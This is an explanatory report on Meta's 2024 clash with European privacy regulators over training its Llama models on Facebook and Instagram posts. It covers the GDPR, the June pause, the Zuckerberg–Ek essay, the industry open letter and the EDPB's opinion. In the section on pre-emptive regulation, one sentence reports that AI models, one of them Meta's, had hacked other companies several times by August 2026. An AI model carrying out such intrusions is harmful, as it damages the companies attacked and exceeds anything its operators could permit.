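# Meta's 2024 appeals to Europe on open-source AI: the Zuckerberg–Ek essay and the "regulatory certainty" letter

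## What dispute with European regulators led to the essay and the letter?

In spring 2024 a dispute began with European regulators over a plan by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to train artificial intelligence (AI) models on what Europeans had posted on Facebook and Instagram. The dispute led to two public appeals to Europe. The first was an essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, and Daniel Ek, who then ran the Swedish music-streaming company Spotify. *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on why Europe should embrace open-source AI* (Zuckerberg and Ek, 2024), which The Economist published on 21 August, argued that Europe should adopt open-source AI and that inconsistent regulation was holding it back. The second was an open letter of 19 September, "Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI", which Meta coordinated and 49 executives, researchers and heads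 of associations signed. One signatory was the chief executive of Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment, which published the full text as *Open letter* (2024).

### What the privacy law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost anything an organisation might do with any information about an identifiable person. A post under someone's name is personal data even if it is public, so a company needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 before it may use the post. The dispute with Meta was mainly about two of these grounds, consent and legitimate interest.

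Consent means that a person agrees by a clear affirmative act. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national privacy regulators agree on common positions, explains the conditions in its guide *Process personal data lawfully*. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A pre-ticked box does not count. Because people must opt in, a company that relies on consent may not use data from those who never answer.

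Under legitimate interest, by contrast, the company does not have to ask first. It must be able to show that its interest is lawful, clear and real, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB adds that the company must consider what people could reasonably expect. Article 21 of the GDPR gives each person a right to object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the objection. This is an opt-out system, so the data of anyone who does not object stays in use. Because many users ignore notices, the choice between consent and legitimate interest largely determines how much data a company with hundreds of millions of users has to train on.

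Two other GDPR rules affect the use of old social media posts. The first, purpose limitation, bars a company from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the context in which people provided the data, the possible consequences for them and the safeguards in place. It is debatable whether training a language model is compatible with sharing holiday photographs in 2011. The second rule forbids the use of sensitive data, such as information on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, outside a list of exceptions that does not include a company's legitimate interest. One exception, for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, may cover a user's own public posts but not what others write about that user.

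National data protection authorities (DPAs) enforce these rules in the EU and in the three other countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead, so the company doesn't have to answer to every authority. Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so its lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The EDPB's *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?* explains that the lead authority investigates, shares its findings, drafts the decision and seeks agreement with the other authorities, which have four weeks to object to a draft. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the matter goes to the EDPB, which can make a decision binding on all of them by a two-thirds majority. This rarely happens, as the EDPB's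 *Cooperation between authorities* says they reach agreement in "the vast majority of cases".

Article 66 also provides a faster route. An authority that sees an urgent need can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which takes two weeks and requires a simple majority. Norway's regulator had already obtained such a decision about Meta in October 2023, according to the list of rulings in the EDPB's *Legal basis*. So although the DPC led on Meta in 2024, it could not count on settling a matter alone if other authorities disagreed.

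### The models, and why Meta wanted the posts

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Meta let others download the weights of its Llama models, which makes them open-weight models. An organisation can run one on its own machines and adapt it with its own data, without sending that data to Meta. Zuckerberg and Ek used "open-source AI" for models of this kind with a permissive licence. The term is disputed because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, also asks for freedom of use and for information about the code and the training data.

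Early Llama models handled only text. The Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans* describes a multimodal model as one that works across text, video, images and audio. A user can show it a photograph and ask what is in it, which is why Meta wanted such models for its Ray-Ban smart glasses.

On 10 June, Stefano Fratta, a director in Meta's privacy policy team, set out the company's case for training its models on Europeans' posts. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) argued that without public posts and comments from Europe, the models would not properly understand regional languages, cultures or the topics people were discussing on social media. Fratta added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, with less openness and clumsier controls. Meta would use adults' public posts,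 comments, photos and captions, but not private messages with friends and family or anything from the accounts of under-18s.

The argument is plausible, because a model trained on little colloquial Polish or Greek will handle it less well. But Fratta offered no measurement of how much worse a model would be without Facebook and Instagram, and books, news sites and the rest of the web also contain European languages. A need for European text also doesn't settle which legal ground applies. Fratta defended legitimate interest on the basis of scale, saying it struck the best balance "for processing public data at the scale necessary to train AI models".

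### From March to June 2024

Meta told the DPC of its plans in March 2024. The DPC's enquiries apparently slowed the launch but did not block it, according to *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* (2024), a chronology on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. On 22 May, Meta began notifying users in the EU and the UK that a new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June. In its announcement, *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, Meta named legitimate interest as the legal ground under both EU and UK law and directed people who disagreed to an objection form. By 10 June, the company had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails, according to Fratta's figures.

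Norway's regulator was the first to question the plan publicly, writing on 4 June that its legality was "doubtful". Two days later noyb (short for "none of your business"), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed complaints in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain, and asked the authorities there to use the urgency procedure before 26 June (noyb, 2024). Its co-founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, had already brought down two agreements on data transfers between the EU and the United States, according to The Next Web's *Meta hit by EU complaint over 'undefined AI tech' using personal data* (2024). The same article put Meta's fines in the first five years of the GDPR at €2.5 billion, over half of the worldwide total.

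The complaints centred on Meta's legal ground for using personal data to train its models. noyb argued that Meta needed consent, and the EU's highest court had already refused to let the company rely on legitimate interest for advertising. That precedent was relevant but not decisive, because a company's interest must be weighed against people's rights separately for each use of the data, and training a language model is a different use from targeting advertisements. noyb's point about sensitive data was harder to answer, because legitimate interest cannot justify using such data and, according to noyb, Meta had admitted that it could not distinguish it from the rest.

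noyb and Meta seemed to be describing different plans for how much data Meta would take. noyb warned that all public and non-public data since 2007, including data from dormant accounts, would go into an undefined "AI technology". Meta said it would use public content from adults. The policy's wording helps explain the difference, since Wolters Kluwer's summary says it covered users' activity and the information they provided, and expressly excluded only private messages with friends and family. noyb was describing the most the policy would allow, while Meta's blog posts described what the company intended to do. Regulators generally took the plan to concern public posts.

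The objection form was also disputed. noyb called it a farce that demanded a login and personal reasons, and the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), which announced the joint complaint in Norway, accused Meta of deliberately making the process cumbersome. Fratta replied that the form was three clicks away and had fewer fields than those of competitors. The Wolters Kluwer chronology describes its author's own test of the form. It presented a reason as mandatory, which could have deterred some people, yet Meta seemed to accept objections without one, generally within seconds. Even after someone objected, Meta could still use a photo or caption in which they appeared on another person's account.

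Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, advised worried users to object before 26 June because training a model on personal data is hard to reverse. His office's press release, *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (HmbBfDI, 2024), also disclosed that the European authorities were still working out whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest or needed explicit consent. The release came two weeks before the policy was due to start and about three months after Meta had first informed the DPC.

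### The pause of 14 June

Meta met the DPC on 13 June and put the training on hold the next day. Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", which followed "intensive engagement" between the two. Meta attributed the pause to the regulators in an update to the 10 June post, where Fratta expressed disappointment at a "request" from the DPC, on behalf of the European authorities, to delay the training. A month later, the news site Axios reported that Meta "was ordered to pause".

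"Ordered" is probably too strong. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can impose a temporary or definitive ban on the use of data, but such an order is a formal act that a company can challenge in court, and neither the Data Protection Commission (DPC) nor Meta mentioned one on the day. The other two descriptions fit together well enough, and the regulator's later account supports both. According to *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the DPC found "a number of issues" with the plan and communicated its concerns, and Meta then informed it of the pause. Calling the pause a free choice would also be misleading, because Meta gave way to a regulator that had the power to ban the training.

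The DPC's reason for acting when it did is less certain. noyb (2024) called the decision a U-turn, claiming that the DPC had at first approved the plan and then yielded to the complaints and to other authorities. The timing fits, and the Hamburg authority had contacted the DPC about complaints. But noyb conceded that nobody had explained the change, and the DPC's account contains no mention of approving the plan.

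No authority had issued a formal decision on whether the plan was lawful. noyb complained that nothing in Meta's privacy policy made the pause binding. In an update of 27 June, the HmbBfDI noted that there was no new date for the training and that the question of the legal ground "remains open".

Meta also withheld its assistant, Meta AI, from Europe, saying that without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". Schrems likened this to collective punishment and pointed out that Meta could go ahead at any time with the data of people who consented. He was right about the law, but relying on consent would almost certainly have given Meta far less data, and it wanted data at scale.

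### The July announcement

In July Meta widened the dispute from the data to the models. It told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model within months, but not in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of regulation in Europe. Axios' *Scoop* reported that later multimodal models would also be withheld. European companies would be unable to use them despite the open licence, and companies elsewhere might be unable to sell products containing them in Europe. Apple had announced a similar step in June for its Apple Intelligence features.

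The statement did not name a law. When a spokesperson repeated it to the German technology site heise online, the site wrote in *Meta: Multimodal AI model not coming to the EU* that it was unclear which EU rules were to blame. Axios reported that the dispute was over how Meta could train on European customers' data under the GDPR, not over the AI Act, the EU's new law on AI systems. Meta said it had briefed regulators months ahead and addressed the minimal feedback it received, but that authorities across the region sent dozens of questions a couple of weeks after the pause.

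That is a fair complaint about timing, but it does not explain why Meta withheld its multimodal models and not its text-only ones. The June pause applied to training large language models in general. Yet *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* noted that Meta still offered its text-only models in the EU, including the new Llama 3.1 family. A Meta representative told Axios that European data was key to getting the region's terminology and culture right. If so, the text-only models lacked that data as much as the multimodal ones did, and Axios reported no reason for treating the two differently.

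Meta compared the EU with the United Kingdom, where data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR, a legacy of EU membership. Meta said that it did not see the same uncertainty there and would release the multimodal model to British users. Its representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. The comparison has some force because the laws are almost the same, so the main difference is how the regulators behave. A company in Britain also deals with only one authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with no others that could object.

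In July, however, the British and EU cases were more alike than Meta's account suggests, because the ICO had also asked Meta to stop. In the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), its executive director for regulatory risk, Stephen Almond, welcomed Meta's response to "our request to pause and review" the plans. The statement came out on 14 June, the same day as the DPC's. When the essay appeared in August, training on users' posts was on hold in both Britain and the EU. The British pause ended sooner. On 13 September the ICO (2024) announced that Meta had decided to resume, after making it simpler for users to object and giving them longer to do so.

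## What did the essay and the letter argue, and who signed them?

In both texts, Meta and its allies argued that open AI models would benefit Europe and that European regulators were hindering this. Zuckerberg and Ek made the wider case in the essay, while the letter focused on privacy law. The Economist published the essay first, and the two men's companies posted it on their own sites two days later.

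### The essay's argument

Zuckerberg and Ek began by arguing that open models stop power from concentrating in a few large companies, give developers the latest advances at low cost and leave institutions with more control over their data. They relied mainly on an analogy with the internet, which largely runs on open-source software. They added that public institutions and researchers were already using Llama to speed up medical research and preserve languages, but named none of them. The claim about control is sound, but the claim about power is weaker because anyone who builds on a company's free model still depends on that company for the next one. Zuckerberg and Ek went on to warn that Europe would not get Meta's next model.

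They then claimed that Europe is well placed to benefit because it has more open-source developers than America, but they gave no figure or source for the comparison. Even if the claim is right, most open-source developers do not train AI models.

Zuckerberg and Ek argued that a fragmented system of "overlapping regulations and inconsistent guidance" was holding these developers back. The only law they named was the GDPR, and the only event they described was the June pause in Meta's training. They wrote that regulators had told Meta to wait "not because any law has been violated" but because the authorities could not agree on how to proceed. That was true, but no authority had found the plan lawful either. They also called the GDPR a "directive", a type of EU law that each country turns into its own legislation. It is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. This small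 error blurs their complaint, which was that authorities applied a common text differently.

Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that regulating against known harms is necessary, but that "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" from new technologies such as open-source AI will stifle innovation. They did not say which harms they considered theoretical. Their example, the GDPR, is a poor one because it is older than the current models and not specific to AI. The AI Act would have been a better one, since it puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not a given model has harmed anyone.

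There is a reasonable case for the principle, because lawmakers who regulate a harm they have never seen may well guess wrong, and companies bear the cost from the first day. But waiting is dangerous when a harm is severe or hard to reverse, and a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Later events have weakened the principle. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote about the risk that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", as Fortune (2025) reported. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. A rule written in 2024 might not have prevented those incidents. But two years is less time than the EU took to write the AI Act, so a legislature that waits for a harm to become known may act very late.

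Zuckerberg and Ek concluded that Europeans would be left with "AI built for someone else". This combines two predictions. The first is that models trained without European posts will reflect Europe less well. Fratta had argued this in June, and Zuckerberg and Ek added no evidence for it. The second is that Meta "won't be able to release" its multimodal Llama in Europe, which presents a business decision as a necessity. Meyer (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* that X had stopped training on Europeans' posts and LinkedIn had not tried to, yet both still offered AI features in Europe.

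The rest of the essay was about European competitiveness in general. Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that Spotify was one of only a few European technology successes and that many of Europe's best AI researchers chose to work elsewhere. They asked for simpler rules and for "clearer policies and more consistent enforcement", but did not propose changing any particular law.

### The letter's argument

*Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* warned that without consistent rules the EU would miss out on open models and multimodal models, which it called "cornerstones of AI innovation". It likened the step from text-only to multimodal models to having five senses instead of one. It also argued that open models strengthen sovereignty, because organisations that use them keep their data to themselves. This is a real advantage for a hospital or ministry with confidential records, whether or not the model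 was trained on Facebook posts.

The letter's signatories complained that regulatory decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable" and that interventions by data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use for training. They argued that companies would not invest tens of billions of euros in generative AI for Europeans without clear, consistently applied rules. They did not cite a specific decision or name an authority.

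The signatories ended the letter by asking for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would also "enable European data to be used in AI training". The second request goes well beyond certainty. If every authority had ruled within a month that Meta needed users' consent, the decisions would have been harmonised, quick and clear, and Meta would have had certainty, but the signatories would not have got what they asked for.

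They came closest to saying so when they called for "a modern interpretation of GDPR provisions that still respects its underlying values". This phrase appears in the copy that lists all the signatories, the copy on Ericsson's site and the Italian newspaper text, Il Sole 24 Ore's *L'Europa ha bisogno di certezza normativa sull'IA* (2024). The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*, and the trade site Social Media Today quoted the sentence without it. In their version, Europe is accused of choosing to "betray" the ambitions of the single market, where the other copies have "contradict".

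The versions also differ in their mention of Meta's AI assistant. heise online quoted a sentence describing it as "on track to become the most used AI assistant in the world". Mobile World Live reported a similar passage and quoted the "betray" wording, so the two probably belonged to one draft, which some journalists received before Meta or the other signatories revised it. The revision removed the promotion of Meta and made the request about the GDPR more explicit. The substance changed little, because Pinsent Masons' version also ended by asking for decisions that allow training on European data.

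The signatories put the benefit of frontier open models at "hundreds of billions of euros" for the European economy. The Ericsson and Il Sole 24 Ore copies of the letter also include a claim that generative AI could raise global GDP by 10 per cent over a decade. The copy with the full list of names omits this claim. The figure resembles an estimate from J.P. Morgan, whose researchers wrote of "as much as 10%", though Ericsson's copy cites only "research". It covers all generative AI worldwide and does not measure how much of Europe's share of the gain depends on training models on Europeans' posts.

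The letter was narrower than the essay. It left out the essay's distinction between known and theoretical harms and its account of Meta's pause, and the signatories described themselves as a group "integral to Europe". But it kept one sentence from the August essay almost word for word, about public institutions and researchers using the models for medical research and preserving languages.

### The AI Act and the Draghi report

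Neither text names the AI Act, but much of the press reported them as attacks on the EU's AI rules. ThePrint ran Reuters' story on the essay under the headline *Meta, Spotify CEOs take aim at European AI regulations*, and The Decoder used *Meta and Spotify CEOs slam EU's AI rules*. Capacity Media headlined its story on the letter *Meta, Ericsson, SAP warn EU AI Act may hinder innovation and competitiveness*. The mistake is understandable, since the Act had entered into force on 1 August and the letter's title refers to regulation of AI. But heise online reported that the letter was primarily about data protection, and Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said it was "not meant to challenge" the Act.

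In an earlier letter, from June 2023, a group of executives wrote that the draft AI Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", according to Fortune (2023), and proposed broad principles and an expert regulator instead. The 2024 signatories made no such demand. The essay is harder to classify. Its passage on theoretical harms reads most naturally as a criticism of laws like the AI Act, but the example that follows is the GDPR.

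The letter's timing owes much to Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president. On 9 September, ten days before the letter, Draghi presented *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024), a report on why the EU was falling behind economically. The letter's backers said they were echoing his report, according to Protothema's *AI* (2024), a Greek news report. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had also just presented her new team, so the people who would decide on any reform were about to take office.

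The Draghi report gave Meta's side some support. In a passage reproduced in Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the 'Brussels Effect'* (2024), Draghi counted around 100 EU technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised laws, such as the AI Act, that dictate business practices in advance to avert potential risks. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe and signed the letter, quoted the same passage in *Draghi on Europe*. Draghi also recommended that European companies pool their data to train open-source models, and warned that limits on storing and processing data stood in the way, as Meyer noted.

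However, the count of 270 regulators covers digital networks, so it does not show that privacy authorities disagreed about AI training. Draghi came closer to the letter's complaint in a September 2025 speech, when he said legal uncertainty over using public web data for training was causing "costly delays" and called for a radical simplification of the GDPR (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

### The signatories

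The copy of the letter with the full list has 49 signatories. The table groups them by job title, although a few could fit in another group. Federico Marchetti, for example, who founded the online fashion retailer YOOX, is listed under fashion.

| Kind of signatory | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 | Mark Zuckerberg; Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist |
| Technology, advertising and online services | 26 | SAP, Ericsson, Spotify, Klarna, Criteo, Photoroom |
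| Industrial, fashion and holding companies | 7 | thyssenkrupp, Pirelli, Prada, EssilorLuxottica, Exor |
| Researchers | 6 | Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi (University of Milan), Marco Baroni (ICREA) |
| Think tanks, associations and advocacy groups | 8 | Tony Blair Institute, ECIPE, Digital Poland Association |

Press counts of the signatories varied, partly because some reporters counted companies and others counted people. Protothema reported thirty companies plus researchers and associations, and ANSA's *Businesses, researchers urge EU to change AI strategy* (2024) reported fifty researchers and companies. Both counts are close, but the list has far fewer companies than the "over 50 prominent companies" reported in The Digital Insider's *Tech industry giants urge EU to streamline AI regulations*. The same article described the letter as an advertisement in the Financial Times. Il Sole 24 Ore printed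 the letter on page 34, and its journalist Tremolada wrote in *EU changes course on Ai and data* that Zuckerberg had paid for its publication.

Some signatories had an obvious stake in Meta's models. Georgi Gerganov created a widely used program for running Llama on ordinary computers, and EssilorLuxottica owns Ray-Ban and makes the brand's smart glasses with Meta. Others had no such link. Ericsson, for one, apparently wanted a more competitive Europe and saw Meta's letter as one way to press for it. When Fortune asked what problems AI regulation was causing Ericsson itself, the company declined to comment and pointed to a LinkedIn post in which its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, complained that the US, China and India were "sprinting ahead" while Europe barely crawled. Nine days before Meta's letter, Ekholm and the chief executive of SAP had signed Ericsson's *Open letter from EU industrial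 leaders on digitalisation, connectivity and competitiveness* (2024).

The Italian think tank I-Com, which signed the letter, described it as a call for a comprehensive EU strategy on AI that balances progress with ethics. The letter contains no such strategy. The 49 signatures therefore show widespread concern about European competitiveness, but they don't show that privacy authorities had blocked each signatory's work.

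OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not sign. A letter praising open models was awkward for companies that sold access to closed ones. Their absence does not mean they were happy with European privacy law. Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 model that same month, as Jackson (2024) noted in *Google, Meta Criticise UK and EU AI Regulations*. Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, did not sign either, though its support would have made the case look less like Meta's own.

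### Criticisms of the reasoning

Both texts depend on the claim that regulation is a main cause of Europe's lag in AI. Tremolada pointed out that Europe had failed to produce giants in search engines, social networks and cloud computing well before generative AI, and thought its real problem was a shortage of computing power. In its March 2026 response to a European Commission consultation on digital rules, Meta (2026) still called the regulatory framework "a primary cause" of decline. It cited a fall in Europe's share of the global market value of technology, media and telecoms companies, from 30% in 2000 to 7%. The GDPR has applied only since 2018, so it cannot explain the earlier part of that fall. Regulation may still make it harder to recover from a late start, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

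The technology writer M.G. Siegler accused Ek of a double standard. Ek had championed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest platforms, because it helped Spotify in its fight with Apple. In *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait* (Siegler), he summed up the essay's distinction between known and theoretical harms as "regulation for thee, but not for me". He also found the partnership odd, since the DMA applies to Meta too. Ek could reply that Apple's treatment of Spotify was an existing practice with identifiable costs, which makes it a known harm in the essay's sense. That argument fits the dispute with Apple but is weaker for the DMA, which sets rules in advance for every company it covers. Siegler shared the essay's dislike of premature rules, so he objected more to Ek's inconsistency than to the principle.

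Hamid Ekbia, who directs the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute at Syracuse University, told Jackson that the EU's approach gives businesses legal certainty because it classifies uses of AI by their risk. He argued that small firms benefit from clarity in law and "not from lack of it", and that the Act's regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings for developing and testing AI systems, support innovation. Ekbia was defending the AI Act, which the letter did not attack, and the letter's signatories also wanted clear rules. His argument answers the essay better, because if rules made in advance can give small firms certainty, pre-emptive regulation does not always stifle innovation. But a small firm may understand its duties and still struggle to pay for compliance.

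Critics most often complained that the letter was vague. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the news site GZERO Media that the signatories called regulation inconsistent across the EU but "don't elaborate on that at all". He listed several EU laws that affect AI companies and noted that the signatories did not explain how these laws conflicted. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* called the letter "a pressure campaign with few specifics".

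The criticism is only partly fair. Wallsten was looking for conflicts between laws, whereas the signatories were complaining about how authorities applied one law, the GDPR, and they did name data protection authorities as the source of the uncertainty. A reader who knew about Meta's pause could work out the rest. Still, the signatories gave no example of authorities disagreeing, although one was available. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the GDPR is unclear on web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and that authorities such as the Dutch and the French had reached slightly different conclusions about it.

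## Were privacy regulators inconsistent, and how did officials respond?

European authorities disagreed about AI training in 2024, and even Meta's best-known opponent said so. But their disagreement better explains why the delay in the EU lasted so long than why Meta had to stop. Regulators had found faults in Meta's plan, and the company went ahead in May 2025 only after changing it.

### What held up the training

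Zuckerberg and Ek had blamed the pause on disagreement among regulators, not a breach of the law. No breach had occurred, because Meta had not yet begun the training.

But disagreement among regulators does not fully explain why Meta paused its plan. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) later said it had also raised problems with the plan before the pause. It did not specify them, but the improvements it credited to Meta in May 2025 suggest what some of them were. These included making the objection form easier to use and ensuring that it worked inside the apps and in every European country. Meta would have had to fix a form that failed in some countries even if every authority had agreed on the law.

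A regulator has reason to make its own past interventions look effective, so the British case is a useful check. The ICO had also asked Meta to pause, even though it had no fellow authorities to disagree with, so disagreement between authorities was not necessary to stop the training. Disagreement probably did prolong the pause in the EU, which lasted more than eleven months, because the DPC spent over three of them waiting for a common European position.

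### How far the authorities disagreed

On the day the letter appeared, Schrems told Meyer that its signatories were "absolutely right that there are conflicting views from the DPAs". He added that some of the authorities' guidelines showed no understanding of how large language models work, and called the criticism "somewhat legitimate". His agreement carries weight because his organisation had filed the complaints that preceded the pause. But he disagreed with Meta on the main question, and wanted the authorities to agree that Meta needed consent.

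Dutch and French regulators did differ over web scraping, as Reiners said. The Dutch authority had long held that a purely commercial interest could not count as a legitimate interest, which would have ruled out much of the scraping by companies. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that view on 4 October 2024, in a case about a tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. The signatories had a fair complaint on this point, and the court dealt with it two weeks after they published the letter.

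These are differences in guidance, however. No two authorities had issued conflicting decisions on Meta's training, and such a conflict was unlikely outside the urgency procedure because the DPC was Meta's lead regulator. The letter, which Meta coordinated, described regulatory decisions as fragmented, and that was too strong for Meta's own case.

Meta also complained, according to Meyer, that regulators were singling it out although many other companies had trained on public internet data. The DPC's record in those months does not support this. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court, having found that X had collected users' posts for its Grok model for months before offering an opt-out. Jackson reported that X agreed to stop permanently. Meta had told the DPC of its plans in advance, and the DPC never took it to court. The complaint is fairer about companies that had scraped the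 web years earlier, before regulators were paying attention.

### Could Meta have asked for consent?

noyb's answer to the whole dispute was that Meta could simply ask. In May 2025, when Meta was about to start, noyb argued that if 10 per cent of users agreed, Meta would have more than enough data to learn Europe's languages. By its own count of roughly 400 million monthly users in Europe, that would be about 40 million people. noyb added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had no access to social media data and still built better models than Meta.

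The comparison with Mistral matters legally because a company relying on legitimate interest must show that it needs the data, which is harder if rivals do better without such posts. But neither noyb nor Fratta tested how much data a model requires. Meta also claimed to want something more specific than grammar and vocabulary. In April 2025 it said its models should understand "the incredible and diverse nuances and complexities that make up European communities". The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) quoted this reason in its *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025), which objected to the plan. The council cited the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on Meta's advertising, which took into account that users could not reasonably expect such a use of their data, and argued that the same held for AI.

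Users' consent would not have covered the friends they write about and photograph, because a user cannot consent on a friend's behalf. Meta would still have needed another legal ground for those people's data, or a reliable way to remove it.

Withdrawing data is also difficult. noyb complained that Meta accepted objections only from people who acted before training began, and that it could hardly recall a Llama model once others had downloaded it. Both points are sound, but the second would also apply to someone who consented and later changed their mind. The main advantage of consent is that it protects people who never read the notice, which noyb saw as the central issue.

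Meta argued that its use of the posts was legal because they were public, it had sent notices and people had the right to object. When noyb sent it a "cease and desist" letter on 14 May 2025, Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

### How officials replied in 2024

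The European Commission responded mildly to the letter. It does not enforce the GDPR against companies, so it could not give the signatories the quick decisions they wanted, but it can propose changes to the law. It hinted at this in a statement to The Wall Street Journal on 19 September. According to OODA Loop's *Meta to European Union*, which summarises the Journal's report, the Commission said it was stepping up its support for AI innovation and expected the incoming justice commissioner to ensure that data protection law met both law enforcement and commercial needs. The mention of commercial needs was the closest the Commission's replies came to a concession. The new commissioner, Michael McGrath of Ireland, took office in December.

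Two other remarks are less clearly replies to the letter. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Jackson by email that all companies were "welcome to offer their services in Europe, provided that they comply" with EU legislation. Jackson's 24 September article covers the letter, but it quotes Regnier after a passage on AI products that Meta and Apple had held back from Europe.

The other remark appears in an AFP report in Fortune, *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU’s decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024), which says a Commission spokesperson had reminded companies "at the time" of their duty to follow EU privacy law. The report came out the morning the letter was published, so "at the time" almost certainly refers to Meta's earlier pause.

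The Irish regulators were more forthcoming. Two DPC commissioners, Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland, spoke to Euronews in Brussels on 20 November. Kroet's *Irish privacy watchdog awaiting clarity from EU on AI regulation* reports that, when asked about the companies' resistance, Hogan said the DPC met all of them individually and that they knew its position "very well". He added that some were unhappy with its approach from time to time and that it sometimes had to go to court, as it had in August.

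But Hogan also accepted part of the letter's premise. "A lot of companies were doing things differently", he said, and the DPC had asked the EDPB for an opinion so that every regulator in Europe would take the same approach. One unsettled question, Sunderland said, was whether personal data continues to exist inside a trained model. The answer determines whether the GDPR applies to the model, so companies had good reason to call the law uncertain.

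### The EDPB's opinion

The DPC had announced that request on 4 September, two weeks before the letter appeared. It made the request under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets an authority ask the EDPB for its view on a matter of general application. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion*, the DPC had never used this power.

It asked four questions: when an AI model is anonymous, how a company can show that legitimate interest is an appropriate ground for developing a model, how it can show this for deploying one, and how unlawful training affects a model's later use. The Data Protection Commission (2024) listed these questions when it welcomed the result. The EDPB adopted its answer, Opinion 28/2024, on 17 December 2024, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

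Anonymity matters because the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models* says that for a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, and very unlikely that anyone could extract their data by querying it. McCann FitzGerald noted that a model designed to supply facts about people in its training data clearly fails this test. For other models, authorities must judge case by case, considering the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The test will probably be harder for open-weight models to meet, because anyone can download one and probe it without the developer's limits.

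On the second and third questions, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a lawful ground for both developing and deploying a model, if the company passes the usual three-step test. First, the company must have a legitimate interest, and the EDPB's examples include building a conversational agent to assist users and detecting fraud. Second, it must need the data, which it does only if there is no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. Third, its interest must be balanced against people's rights.

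McCann FitzGerald expected the second step to cause the most argument, because developers of large models want as much data as possible. The third step depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* lists the data's public availability as one of the relevant criteria, which helps Meta. A company can also improve its position with safeguards, such as making people harder to identify in the finished model.

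The answer to the fourth question affects businesses that use other companies' models. If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, a regulator's measures against the developer can extend to the developer's later use of the model. Another company that deploys the model must first make its own proper assessment, and may avoid a breach if it does. The GDPR does not apply to the use of a truly anonymous model unless someone feeds it new personal data.

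The opinion undermined noyb's simplest argument, that companies always need consent to train AI, but it did not address two of noyb's others. McCann FitzGerald pointed out that the EDPB left aside whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, and how to handle sensitive data such as health information. On sensitive data, the EDPB only recalled the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together in bulk, the ban on using sensitive data covers all of it. That could be a serious problem for anyone training on hundreds of millions of people's posts.

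Sunderland said that the opinion would give industry "greater clarity and guidance". The opinion gave the authorities common criteria but did not settle whether any particular company's training was lawful. McCann FitzGerald expected regulators' decisions to take at least a year to appear.

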